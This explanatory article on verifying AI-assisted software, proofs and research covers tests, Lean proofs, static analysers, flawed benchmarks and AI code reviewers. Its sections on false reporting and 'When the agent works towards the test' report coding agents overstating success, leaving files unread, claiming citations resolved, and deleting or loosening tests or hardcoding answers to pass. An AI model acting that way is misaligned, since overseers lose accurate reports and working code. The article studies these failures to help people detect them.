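# Human and Automated Verification of AI-Assisted Software and Research

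## What has to be verified, and who or what can check it

Verification of AI-assisted work means checking whether code, proofs, data analyses and papers made with the help of AI models are right. Most of the methods, such as program testing and peer review, are older than language models, but the volume of work to check is new. In October 2026 OpenAI placed 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one public repository, with a formal version for only about 42 per cent of the main results. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, expect that software will do most of the checking of such output, if anything does, and that AI agents will increasingly run that software.

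Four kinds of checker can verify AI-assisted work. An automated check is a program that applies fixed rules, such as a compiler, a test, a static analyser (which looks for faults in code without running it) or a proof checker. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads an output and reports suspected errors. A domain expert knows the subject, method or codebase that a given error involves. People without that knowledge can also check outputs if they follow an explicit procedure and write down each step. Each kind of check is a layer, meaning a stage the output passes through before it is used. "Automation" means automated checks and AI reviewers together.

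### One build, from request to release

Suppose a gym chain with 4,000 members wants a program to calculate its monthly invoices and a two-page report on whether last winter's discount kept members from leaving. The marketing manager writes a page of numbered requirements, such as that members pay no fee for public holidays, that the discount comes off before tax, and that the program logs failed payments.

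A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, writes the program. Automated tests run after every change, and the agent revises the code until they pass. The agent then summarizes what it has done. A second model, the AI reviewer, compares the new code with the requirements and lists what looks wrong. Two domain experts then check the program. The company's only developer, who knows the older programs it has to connect to, goes first, and then the accountant works through a handful of invoices by hand.

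The agent now analyzes last winter's data and drafts the report around a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed. A statistician ought to read the report, but the company has none, so the manager serves as the non-expert layer. The manager uses a checklist to check whether each number in the text appears in the output and whether each reference exists, and writes down every answer. After the invoices go out on the first of the month, the members do the checking.

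Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners and researchers who program with AI for *AI-Generated Code Issues*. All of them similarly combined several ways of checking code. Reading the code by hand was the most common, alongside tests, and interviewees often mentioned asking another model for a review.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Every check in the gym's build involves three things, which Eigner and colleagues call the claim, the artefact and the verdict. The claim is what the author asserts or wants, for example that members pay nothing for days when the gyms are shut, or that the discount reduced cancellations. The artefact is the code, formal statement or script that a person or tool checks. The verdict is the result of checking the artefact, such as "all tests passed" or "p < 0.05".

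A verdict can be wrong about the artefact, but a good tool prevents this. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms; if a sound statistics package returns a p-value, that is the p-value for those data and that test. The artefact can also fail to match the claim, and the verdict doesn't show whether it does. The gym's tests can all pass on a program that bills the wrong days, because the agent wrote both the tests and the code from the same reading of one sentence.

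Engineers have long made a version of this distinction. NASA's *IV&V Overview* distinguishes verification ("Are we building the product right?") from validation ("Are we building the right product?"). Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and illustrates it with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one program returns [1,2,3,4], keeping one copy of the 2. Another returns [1,3,4], removing the 2 entirely because it occurred twice. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request. A formal condition on the output would specify which result the program must return, but only the user knows which one they wanted.

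A stronger method of verification does not help when the condition being checked is wrong. A test checks the condition on the inputs that somebody thought of, a runtime check on every execution that actually happens, and a proof on all possible inputs.

The clearest documented cases come from mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write the argument up in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. This showed that the theorem was true, but not that the user's argument for it was valid.

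The same thing happened with a research-level proof. OpenAI published its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, along with Lean code. One lemma in the written paper bounds *m* derivatives of a certain solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the source term. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, which the Lean code establishes, but they object that readers cannot cite the code as support for the written lemma.

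Automation already closes part of this gap. When asked whether that lemma matched its Lean version, GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy in under four minutes. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. This is a worst-case result, so an automated reviewer could still be right about most ordinary sentences. The firmer limit is that a model can compare an artefact only with what the author wrote down.

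Eigner and colleagues, who build an audit procedure on the two gaps, ran into this limit with the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for non-negative x is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the claim is true only if 0.37 is a rounded value. Their tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, but could not determine which was intended. A vote among several models would not have settled it either, since models that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other.

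### The classes of error

The gym's build can contain eight classes of error, which differ mainly in what a checker needs to detect them.

| Error class | Example from the gym's build | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | The program crashes on a member with no leaving date | The program and the right input |
| Departure from the written specification | The discount comes off after tax, not before | The requirements |
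| Specification that misses the intent | The manager wrote "public holidays" but meant every day the gyms are shut, including a week in August | The manager's intention |
| Broken domain convention | Refunds on annual plans divide by 365 in a leap year, where the accountant counts actual days | Bookkeeping practice |
| Omission | There is no log of failed payments | The complete list of requirements |
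| Fault that depends on distant code | The agent renamed the fee function, and the reminder-letter program still calls the old name | The company's other programs |
| Poor maintainability | The tax calculation appears in three places | A sense of how the code will have to change |
| False or overstated reporting | The agent's summary says it tested all members when it tested 50; the report cites a paper that does not exist, and borrows a colleague's method without credit | The record of the work, and the earlier literature |

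The best available count of how often each problem occurs comes from Tufano and colleagues, who examined 914 code changes that seemed to repair AI-generated code, 299 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, and their interviews. Wrong behaviour made up 38.8 per cent of the problems, failures to build or to pass static checks about a quarter, and poor maintainability 11.8 per cent. Some of the material dates from 2022, so these shares partly reflect older models. The method also counts only problems that developers noticed and wrote about. Unsuitable algorithms appeared 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the repaired code, probably because developers seldom keep a program whose whole logic is visibly wrong.

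Omissions are easy to overlook because a reader of code sees only what is there. They also tend to occur in work that is otherwise good. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median failed run of a base model still passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested behaviour, and the failures that the researchers read typically lacked one or two requirements. Later changes can also introduce omissions. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, one developer asked for a set of methods and got them, but when the developer asked for an extension, the model dropped the methods while adding it.

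Whether an AI reviewer catches a breach of a domain convention depends largely on whether the code contains a hint. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions and had Claude review each function five times without a specification. Claude caught a fixed 365-day divisor in an insurance calculation every time. Another function interpolated interest rates in a straight line, where bond markets use logarithms, and Claude declared it correct every time. Zietsman attributes the difference to the hard-coded 365 being a familiar warning sign, while the interest-rate code looks normal. A further test in March 2026 used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, Gemini and Amazon Q. All four caught a bug in electricity billing in every run, but none, in 20 runs, caught a breach of a rule for coding medical diagnoses. These experiments are tiny, and their author chose the bugs. Newer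 models may well have learned the medical coding rule, but they could not learn a company's unpublished convention from public text.

AI agents that can search all of a project's files seem to handle defects that span distant parts of the code much better than violations of the project's unstated rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in changes to ten open-source projects and asked three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1) to review and repair them. Where the code alone revealed the defect, as with a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, each model succeeded in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. Where the defect broke a project's rule about which part may depend on which, or which tests a new command needs, each succeeded in between 5 and 19 of 45 runs. Nine free static-analysis tools with their default settings detected 8 of the 31 defects, but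 Wynter's company sells a competing checker, so this comparison deserves some caution.

Reviewers have long found many maintainability problems, which cause no immediate harm when software is released. In 2009, Mäntylä and Lassenius reported in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* that 75 per cent of the defects found in industrial and student reviews did not affect the software's visible behaviour.

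False reporting differs from the other classes in that the work itself may be fine, so the agent's summary has to be checked separately against the log of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 summaries from real sessions with the logs and found at least one false or unsupported statement in 37 per cent of them. In a separate set of statements that users had challenged, overstated success was by far the most common kind. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Agents also misreport their reviews. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs, and most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

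References and credit also need to be verified, since they too are claims about where the work came from. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a Qwen3.6 agent that reported that all its citations resolved, one round after the evaluator had told it that none matched. A program can check whether a cited paper exists, but missing credit is harder to detect because somebody has to know the earlier work.

### Expertise is relative to the error

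The right-hand column of the table shows why "expert" is a poor label for a person. The marketing manager knows the most about holidays and is probably the only one who would notice that the August week is missing, but she is not an expert on the regression in the report. A visiting statistician would understand the regression but could read the holiday rule repeatedly without suspecting an error. The developer knows about the reminder letters but has no opinion on leap years.

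AI reviewers are just as uneven. One of Zietsman's bugs swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it in all five runs, while Claude and Codex missed it every time. Claude's output even described the swapped figures as the official rule.

According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), questions and remarks about understanding the code make up 31 per cent of human comments on human-written code and 17 per cent on agent-written code. Another 4 to 6 per cent of human comments share knowledge by pointing to existing code, which AI reviewers do less often. These are counts of comments, so they don't show how often the comments uncover errors.

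### Catches, escapes and how to count them

A catch is a real error that a verification layer finds and a person or tool then confirms. An escape is an error that gets past a layer and is found later. Recall is the share of existing errors that a layer finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real errors.

Suppose the gym's program contains ten errors when it reaches the AI reviewer. The reviewer reports eight suspected errors, and the developer confirms six and dismisses two. The reviewer's recall is therefore 6/10, or 60 per cent, and its precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent. Of the four errors it missed, three are repeated calculations that will make the program harder to change later, and the fourth is the holiday rule. After the developer repairs the six confirmed errors, the manager looks at some sample invoices and reports one problem, the August week. Her precision is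 100 per cent, and her recall is 1/4, or 25 per cent, because four errors remained when she checked.

The manager looks like the weaker layer on recall alone, but the one error she caught affects 4,000 invoices, so severity has to be recorded too. Eigner and colleagues grade a mismatch as critical if the statement has changed or a claim of success would be false, major if a quantitative detail differs or a claim goes unchecked, and minor if only the form differs. The holiday rule is critical on that scale. The scale was not designed for repeated calculations, but they would reasonably count as minor.

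In real work, nobody knows the total number of errors, which is needed to calculate recall. To get a known total, researchers plant errors themselves (seeded errors) or have people carefully label a sample, and the result depends heavily on what they include. Yang and colleagues labelled the statements in their agents' summaries and then tested how well GPT-6 Astra detected the false ones. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it reached 60 per cent recall and 79 per cent precision. With a procedure built on the researchers' list of typical misstatements, the same model reached 87 per cent recall and 91 per cent precision, so a recall figure applies to a model together with its instructions.

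*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines reviews of changes to projects' instruction files for coding agents. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each in its own review tool, recovered between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent of the concerns in a human-checked list. The list contained only points that earlier reviewers had raised, including whether a rule was needed at all, so a model would have received no credit for finding a different, genuine problem.

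Even the numerator requires a rule for what counts as a catch or an escape. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku at its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, but 16 of those reviews described the defect. All 28 are escapes if the gym's release process uses only the "accept" or "reject" verdict, but 16 of them are catches if the developer also reads the comments and confirms the defects described.

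## Tests, static analysers and proof checkers

Automated checks differ in who supplies the condition they check, as well as in how many inputs they cover. Whoever writes a test supplies an expected result for each input. A static analyser comes with a fixed list of faults to look for. A proof checker can verify almost any property that a person can state exactly, provided somebody also finds a proof.

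### What a passing test establishes

To run a test, the test runner calls the program with a chosen input, compares the output with the expected result, and reports a pass or a failure. A pass shows that the program returned the expected result for that input on that machine. Inferring that the program also handles other inputs correctly is a guess, though often a good one.

The gym's invoices show how the guess can fail. The manager's requirements take the discount off before tax, so with tax at 20 per cent, a fee of 40 and a discount of 10 should give (40 − 10) × 1.2 = 36. Suppose the coding agent writes this instead:

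```python
def invoice(fee, discount):
    return fee * 1.2 - discount   # discount comes off after tax

assert invoice(40, 0) == 48
assert invoice(0, 0) == 0
```

Both tests pass. They also run the function's only line, so a coverage tool, which records the lines that run during testing, reports 100 per cent. But when the discount is zero, the order of the two steps makes no difference. No test checks `invoice(40, 10)`, where the order does matter and the program returns 38.

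Mutation testing is a stricter measure of a test suite. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as turning the minus sign into a plus, and reruns the tests on each altered copy. If the tests still pass, they do not check that part of the code. The copy with the plus sign passes both tests above, so the tool would report that no test checks the discount.

The agent can respond by adding a test. If it overlooked the tax rule when it wrote the function, it may well make the same mistake when calculating the expected result and write `assert invoice(40, 10) == 38`. The suite now has full coverage and catches the altered sign, but the invoices are still wrong. Coverage and mutation testing both compare the tests with the code, so discovering that 38 should be 36 requires checking the requirement.

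Some indirect evidence suggests that tests written by models share the models' blind spots. Zietsman cites 2025 work on generated test cases in which the errors of model-written checks clustered tightly, while human errors varied widely. The models' tests concentrated on the failures that models tend to produce and neglected human ones. Such a suite might still be rather good at catching a model's mistakes.

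Testers can catch a shared misreading by taking the expected result from a source other than the code, as the gym's accountant does when working through invoices by hand. In Zietsman's three experiments, test scenarios written from the domain's rules caught all 15 planted bugs, including the interest-rate and medical-coding errors that AI reviewers missed. The scenarios had an advantage, because their author already knew where the bugs were. Developers' actual test suites check less. Eigner and colleagues cite a standard programming benchmark on which a substantial share of the solutions marked correct failed once researchers made the tests more thorough.

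### Tests that are themselves wrong

Tests can also reject a correct program. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects that AI companies long used to compare coding models. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, but not the tests, and is counted as solving the task only if every test passes. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

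OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required specific implementation details that the description left open. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions that the description did not specify.

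One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Another task's description covered only one fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI chose the audited tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not cover 362 of the 500. Each flawed task had previously passed three expert reviews.

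A model can also pass this benchmark's tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Passing the tests still showed that the code worked, but it no longer measured the skill OpenAI wanted to measure.

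OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so thin that an incomplete repair passes. This was the fault engineers named most often for 9.4 per cent of the tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1 per cent. Both reviews looked only at 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, partly from records of failed attempts. A test that wrongly passes every attempt leaves no such record, so the true share of tasks with thin tests is probably higher.

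Even a sound suite covers less than a project's maintainers care about, and they reject some code that passes every test.

### When the agent works towards the test

A coding agent that has to make a test pass can repair the program, but it can get the same passing result by deleting the test, loosening the comparison, or writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers.

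METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed successful runs on its software tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and judged at least 16 per cent of those runs illegitimate. The benchmark SpecBench compares an agent's success rate on tests it can use with its rate on held-out tests. In the worst tenth of cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the code. Most of those failures came from features that interacted badly or from neglected edge cases, and few came from deliberate tricks. A wide gap therefore shows that the visible tests overstated how well the code works, whether or not the agent cheated.

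Newer models generally cheat less on a given task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, cheated on an impossible problem in 37.5 per cent of attempts, down from 45 per cent for earlier Opus models. But people give newer models longer tasks, on which cheating is more common. The practical defence is to keep some tests where the agent cannot read or edit them, and to require a person to approve any change to the rest.

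### What static analysers and fuzzers look for

A static analyser parses source code into a tree of statements and expressions and works out which statements can follow which. It then tracks approximate facts along these paths, such as that a variable may be empty or that some text came from an untrusted source. When a fact conflicts with one of its rules, it prints a warning with the line number.

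In the gym's program, current members have no leaving date, so an analyser that tracks empty values flags the line that subtracts that date from today's. A test would find the crash only if somebody thought to include a current member. Compilers do some of this checking too, such as when they reject a call to a function that no longer exists.

No algorithm can determine for every program whether a given kind of fault can occur when it runs, so static analysers approximate. Some allow for every possible path through the code, and therefore warn about some faults that cannot happen. A clean report from one of these can establish that a certain fault is absent. Others report a fault only when there is strong evidence for it, so they miss some real ones. A clean report from the lighter tools in everyday use means only that none of the enabled rules matched.

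The faulty `invoice` function would pass any general-purpose analyser, because subtracting a number after a multiplication is ordinary arithmetic. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that faults of this type, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. This is probably much of the reason the analysers in Wynter's experiment missed most of the planted defects, many of which broke one project's own rules. If a team writes such a rule in a form the analyser accepts, the analyser can enforce it on every later change.

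Fuzzers are a cross between the two methods. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the program on each, and checks for events that are wrong in any program, such as a crash or a read outside the program's own memory. Because it needs no expected results, it can run unattended for months, but it also can't detect an invoice for 38. To catch that error, somebody has to add an assertion, a line that halts the program when a stated condition is false. AI agents can now propose assertions after reading the code, and a fuzzer can then search for inputs that make them fail. If an assertion fails, either the code is wrong or the agent misinterpreted it.

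### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an expression of that type. The author first writes the statement. A person or a model then writes the proof, usually as a series of commands that Lean expands into a single expression. A small program called the kernel works out the type of that expression by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If they match, Lean accepts the proof.

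A proof checker's kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) takes this as a reason to let AI write proofs, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Lean gives authors two legitimate ways to leave something unproved: marking the gap with `sorry` or adding an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists everything unproved that a theorem depends on, so a reader can detect both. uda-lab reports only Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry` for its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a certain weak sense. A reader can run that check in seconds, but checking that the theorem is the intended one takes longer.

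### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Imagine that the gym's developer wants a guarantee that no discount can make an invoice negative, leaving tax aside. A model returns this:

```lean
theorem invoice_not_negative (fee discount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ fee - discount :=
  Nat.zero_le (fee - discount)
```

The first two lines state that `fee - discount` is at least zero for any natural numbers `fee` and `discount`. The last line proves this by applying `Nat.zero_le`, the library theorem that every natural number is at least zero, to `fee - discount`. The kernel makes the substitution, gets exactly the stated theorem, and accepts the proof.

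The natural numbers have no negatives, however, so Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. This makes 40 − 50 equal 0, and the theorem is true for that reason. The billing program uses numbers that can be negative, so a fee of 40 with a voucher for 50 comes to −10, and the gym would owe the member money. If the developer replaces `Nat` with `Int`, Lean's type for whole numbers with a sign, the statement becomes false and cannot be proved.

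Bastounis and colleagues give a subtler example of a default value that hides a problem. A textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x₁ + x₂ = n, it always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so neither the smallest number nor r exists. A Lean version still compiles. To find the smallest element, it uses the library function `sInf`, which returns 0 for an empty set, so in Lean r is 1 and the identity holds.

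Such results are more likely because a model translates by writing a version, running Lean, and revising until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof ends the loop, including one that has little to do with the text. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a correct argument, using diagonalisation, that the trace of A² is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The model returned a shorter proof without the diagonalisation. This change did no harm, but when the original argument is wrong, the same loop pushes the model towards a different one. Asking a model to translate the Lean code back into English helps only if that translation is accurate.

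Formal specifications for software have the same weakness. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write programs and prove in Lean that they meet a specification. Using agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, they found arguably erroneous reference specifications in 80 of 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's makers had accepted. The errors are described as arguable because two specifications can formalise different but defensible readings of the same sentence. The audit also shows that by spring 2026 AI agents could find many such errors when asked.

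### The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify OpenAI's argument. One lemma needs *m* + 4 derivatives in the paper but *m* + 5 in Lean because the two proofs sum different series. The terms shrink with the third power of the frequency in the paper and with the fourth power in the Lean proof, which therefore needs one more derivative.

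Bastounis and colleagues document a second mismatch in a lemma that shows that two solutions must coincide. Part of the argument bounds the effect of pressure at the edge of a region of radius R. Write B for the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities in that region, A for the size of that difference's gradient, and C for a constant that does not depend on R. The two bounds are:

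- in the paper, (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
- in Lean, C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

The last terms of the two bounds agree once the factor 1/R is multiplied in. The other terms differ because only the Lean bound contains A. The paper has an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but this can't eliminate A, so the Lean result does not imply the paper's. The Lean version is stronger in that it holds at every time rather than almost every time. GPT-6 Astra also found the mismatch between the bounds when asked.

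Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can reasonably ignore the matter. But they argue that mathematicians value a famous proof largely for its reusable methods, which they will take from the paper because hardly anyone will read the code. If the paper contained a faulty lemma, mathematicians would reuse it, and it would also enter the texts on which later models train.

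### What the undecidability theorem covers

The theorem behind the slogan that faithful translation is "harder than the halting problem" concerns definitions like that of *n* above. It covers all polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients in *n* and a fixed number of unknowns, nine or more. For each equation, the phrase "the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers" refers to something only if such an *n* exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every such equation, whether such an *n* exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. The set of equations for which one does is Σ⁰₂-complete, meaning that the question is as hard as any of the form "is there an *n* such that, for all *x*, …?" A further theorem shows that the difficulty rises without limit as the alternations of "there is" and "for all"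 get longer.

The step from equations to translation assumes that the translator must always answer, either with a faithful version or by declaring the text untranslatable, and that it must declare the text untranslatable whenever the object in question does not exist. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "undecided", or to one that writes "suppose such an *n* exists" openly into the Lean statement. Human referees could not settle every equation on the list either. The theorem therefore rules out only a guarantee that covers every text.

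Evidence on how often models mistranslate ordinary mathematics is still mostly anecdotal. In spring 2026 researchers at Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 verified declarations. They had used mainly other AI models to check that the translations preserved the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues recount what Lean users found when they examined the results. The project reported that it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but a reader could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. These findings come from forum posts about particular books, so they do not give an error rate for all 26, but they show that basic mistakes could remain after Lean had accepted thousands of proofs and AI models had reviewed the translations.

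### The 719 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics raised the same question about a much larger body of work. Adrien (2026), in *Une IA produit 719 démonstrations mathématiques inédites*, dates the release to 6 October and attributes the manuscripts to an experimental internal model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers a day later, while Eigner and colleagues give 719 papers in 372 families. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", and OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

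For the roughly 42 per cent of main results that have a Lean version, a mathematician no longer has to check the proof to know that the formal statement holds, but still has to compare that statement, including every definition it uses, with the claim. How long this takes varies greatly. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but a student could check the statement in a minute because it involves only whole numbers and powers. Checking the statement of a theorem about an object that takes forty pages to define would take much longer.

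No proof checker has verified the other 58 per cent of main results, so someone has to read those proofs or trust a model's reading of them.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced the largest effort so far to prove properties of existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

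The work started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. Each test's entry point is a small program that feeds arbitrary data into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software converted each test into a formal statement about all inputs up to 64 megabytes. Claude then had to prove the statement in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

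EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

The proofs cover every input, so they provide far more assurance than any fuzzer, which only samples inputs. Memory errors are among the faults that attackers exploit most. But a library can silently drop half of a document and still exit normally. The proofs also do not cover functions that the entry points never reach, or the different instructions that the compiler generates for the processors in most servers and laptops.

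According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. This comes closer to what a user means by "correct", because it concerns what the code produces. But the standard is written in English and had to be translated into a formal version, so the proof again depends on whether the translation is right.

### Bugs in programs that had been proved correct

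Documented failures of proved software come from outside the proof, in an unproved part of the program, in the specification, or in the environment where the program runs.

Cryspen makes libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified components. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, the company reports that in a decade of experience, bugs repeatedly turned up in unverified parts, such as the code that adapts a library to a platform, while large verified components stayed free of them. Developers and users often found those bugs through manual review and testing.

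One such bug was in the layer of libcrux that calls special processor instructions. Symbolic Software (2026) objects to describing it as a mere fault in an internal layer, because users of the library got wrong cryptographic results. Both descriptions are accurate, since the proof held for the part it covered but the library as a whole still failed.

In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error inside the verified part, in the formal specification of a decompression step for ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to withstand quantum computers. An error there is more troubling because a proof can only show agreement with the specification. Symbolic Software is in an open dispute with Cryspen, which it accuses of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes, so its claims about the company's conduct need some caution. The specification is public, and anyone who knows the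 standard can compare the two.

The environment was at fault in lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the library with extensive help from Claude. The library's own code produced no memory errors in 105 million executions, a strong result for a program that handles untrusted files. The testing did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover: one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which compiled Lean programs depend, and a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker stop a program from working.

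Announcements rarely make these boundaries clear. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced an effort to formally verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton examined the finished work and found strong guarantees for some parts, some known limits, and gaps the developers had not known about.

### Which errors these tools catch

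Automated checks are strongest where "wrong" means the same thing in every program, and weakest where it depends on what somebody wanted.

| Error class | Most useful automated check | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | Static analyser, fuzzer or no-crash proof | Faults in the runtime or the hardware |
| Departure from the written specification | Test of the deciding case, or a proof | Requirements that nobody turned into a test or formal statement |
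| Specification that misses the intent | None | The whole class |
| Broken domain convention | Test with results that an expert worked out | Conventions that the test's author did not know |
| Omission | Test written from the requirements, before the code | Features that the requirements also leave out |
| Fault that depends on distant code | Compiler, static analyser, existing tests | Programs outside the project that rely on the code |
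| Poor maintainability | Detector of repeated or tangled code | Whether the design suits future changes |
| False or overstated reporting | Script that compares the summary with the log or looks up references | Misleading emphasis, missing credit |

For conventions and omissions, no tool in the table has anything to compare the code with until a person writes down what is required. Once an expert has written the interest-rate rule into a test, for example, a machine can check every later version of the program against it.

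Research claims vary in a similar way. Eigner and colleagues consider identities and inequalities well covered, because a program can check an exact certificate for them. They class most results in statistics, simulation and differential equations as partly covered, and empirical claims that need new data as not covered. In the gym's report, a script can rerun the regression and confirm the printed coefficient. But if the manager offered the discount mainly to members who were going to stay anyway, the script cannot establish that the discount kept members from leaving.

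## AI models as code reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a change to the code and reports whatever looks wrong, without needing a separate rule for each kind of error. It uses much the same material as a human reviewer. A model that has the gym's requirements can detect that the code applies the discount after tax instead of before, an error no general-purpose analyser would flag. But the model may miss the error or report one that does not exist, and how often it does either changes with every new model.

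### How a review agent works

A review begins when a developer or a coding agent proposes a change. The reviewer, usually also an agent, receives the added and deleted lines (the diff), the author's description, and a copy of the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. It opens files, searches for other code that uses the changed parts, and sometimes runs tests or short scripts before listing its findings, with the most serious first.

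*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded the steps ten models took when reviewing code. Reading and searching made up 75 per cent of the steps, and running code only 8 per cent. Running code can reveal faults, though. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on some of them, and found that it worked on only two of nine live-stream pages. Half of Opus 5's reviews lasted at least 35 steps, while half of those by its main rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, were over by step 17.

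Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few lines around it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run code.

Some AI code review products use several agents. Anthropic's Code Review assigns more agents to larger changes, cross-checks their findings to remove false alarms, and sorts the remaining findings by severity, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early*. A review takes about 20 minutes on average.

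### The design of CRBugBench

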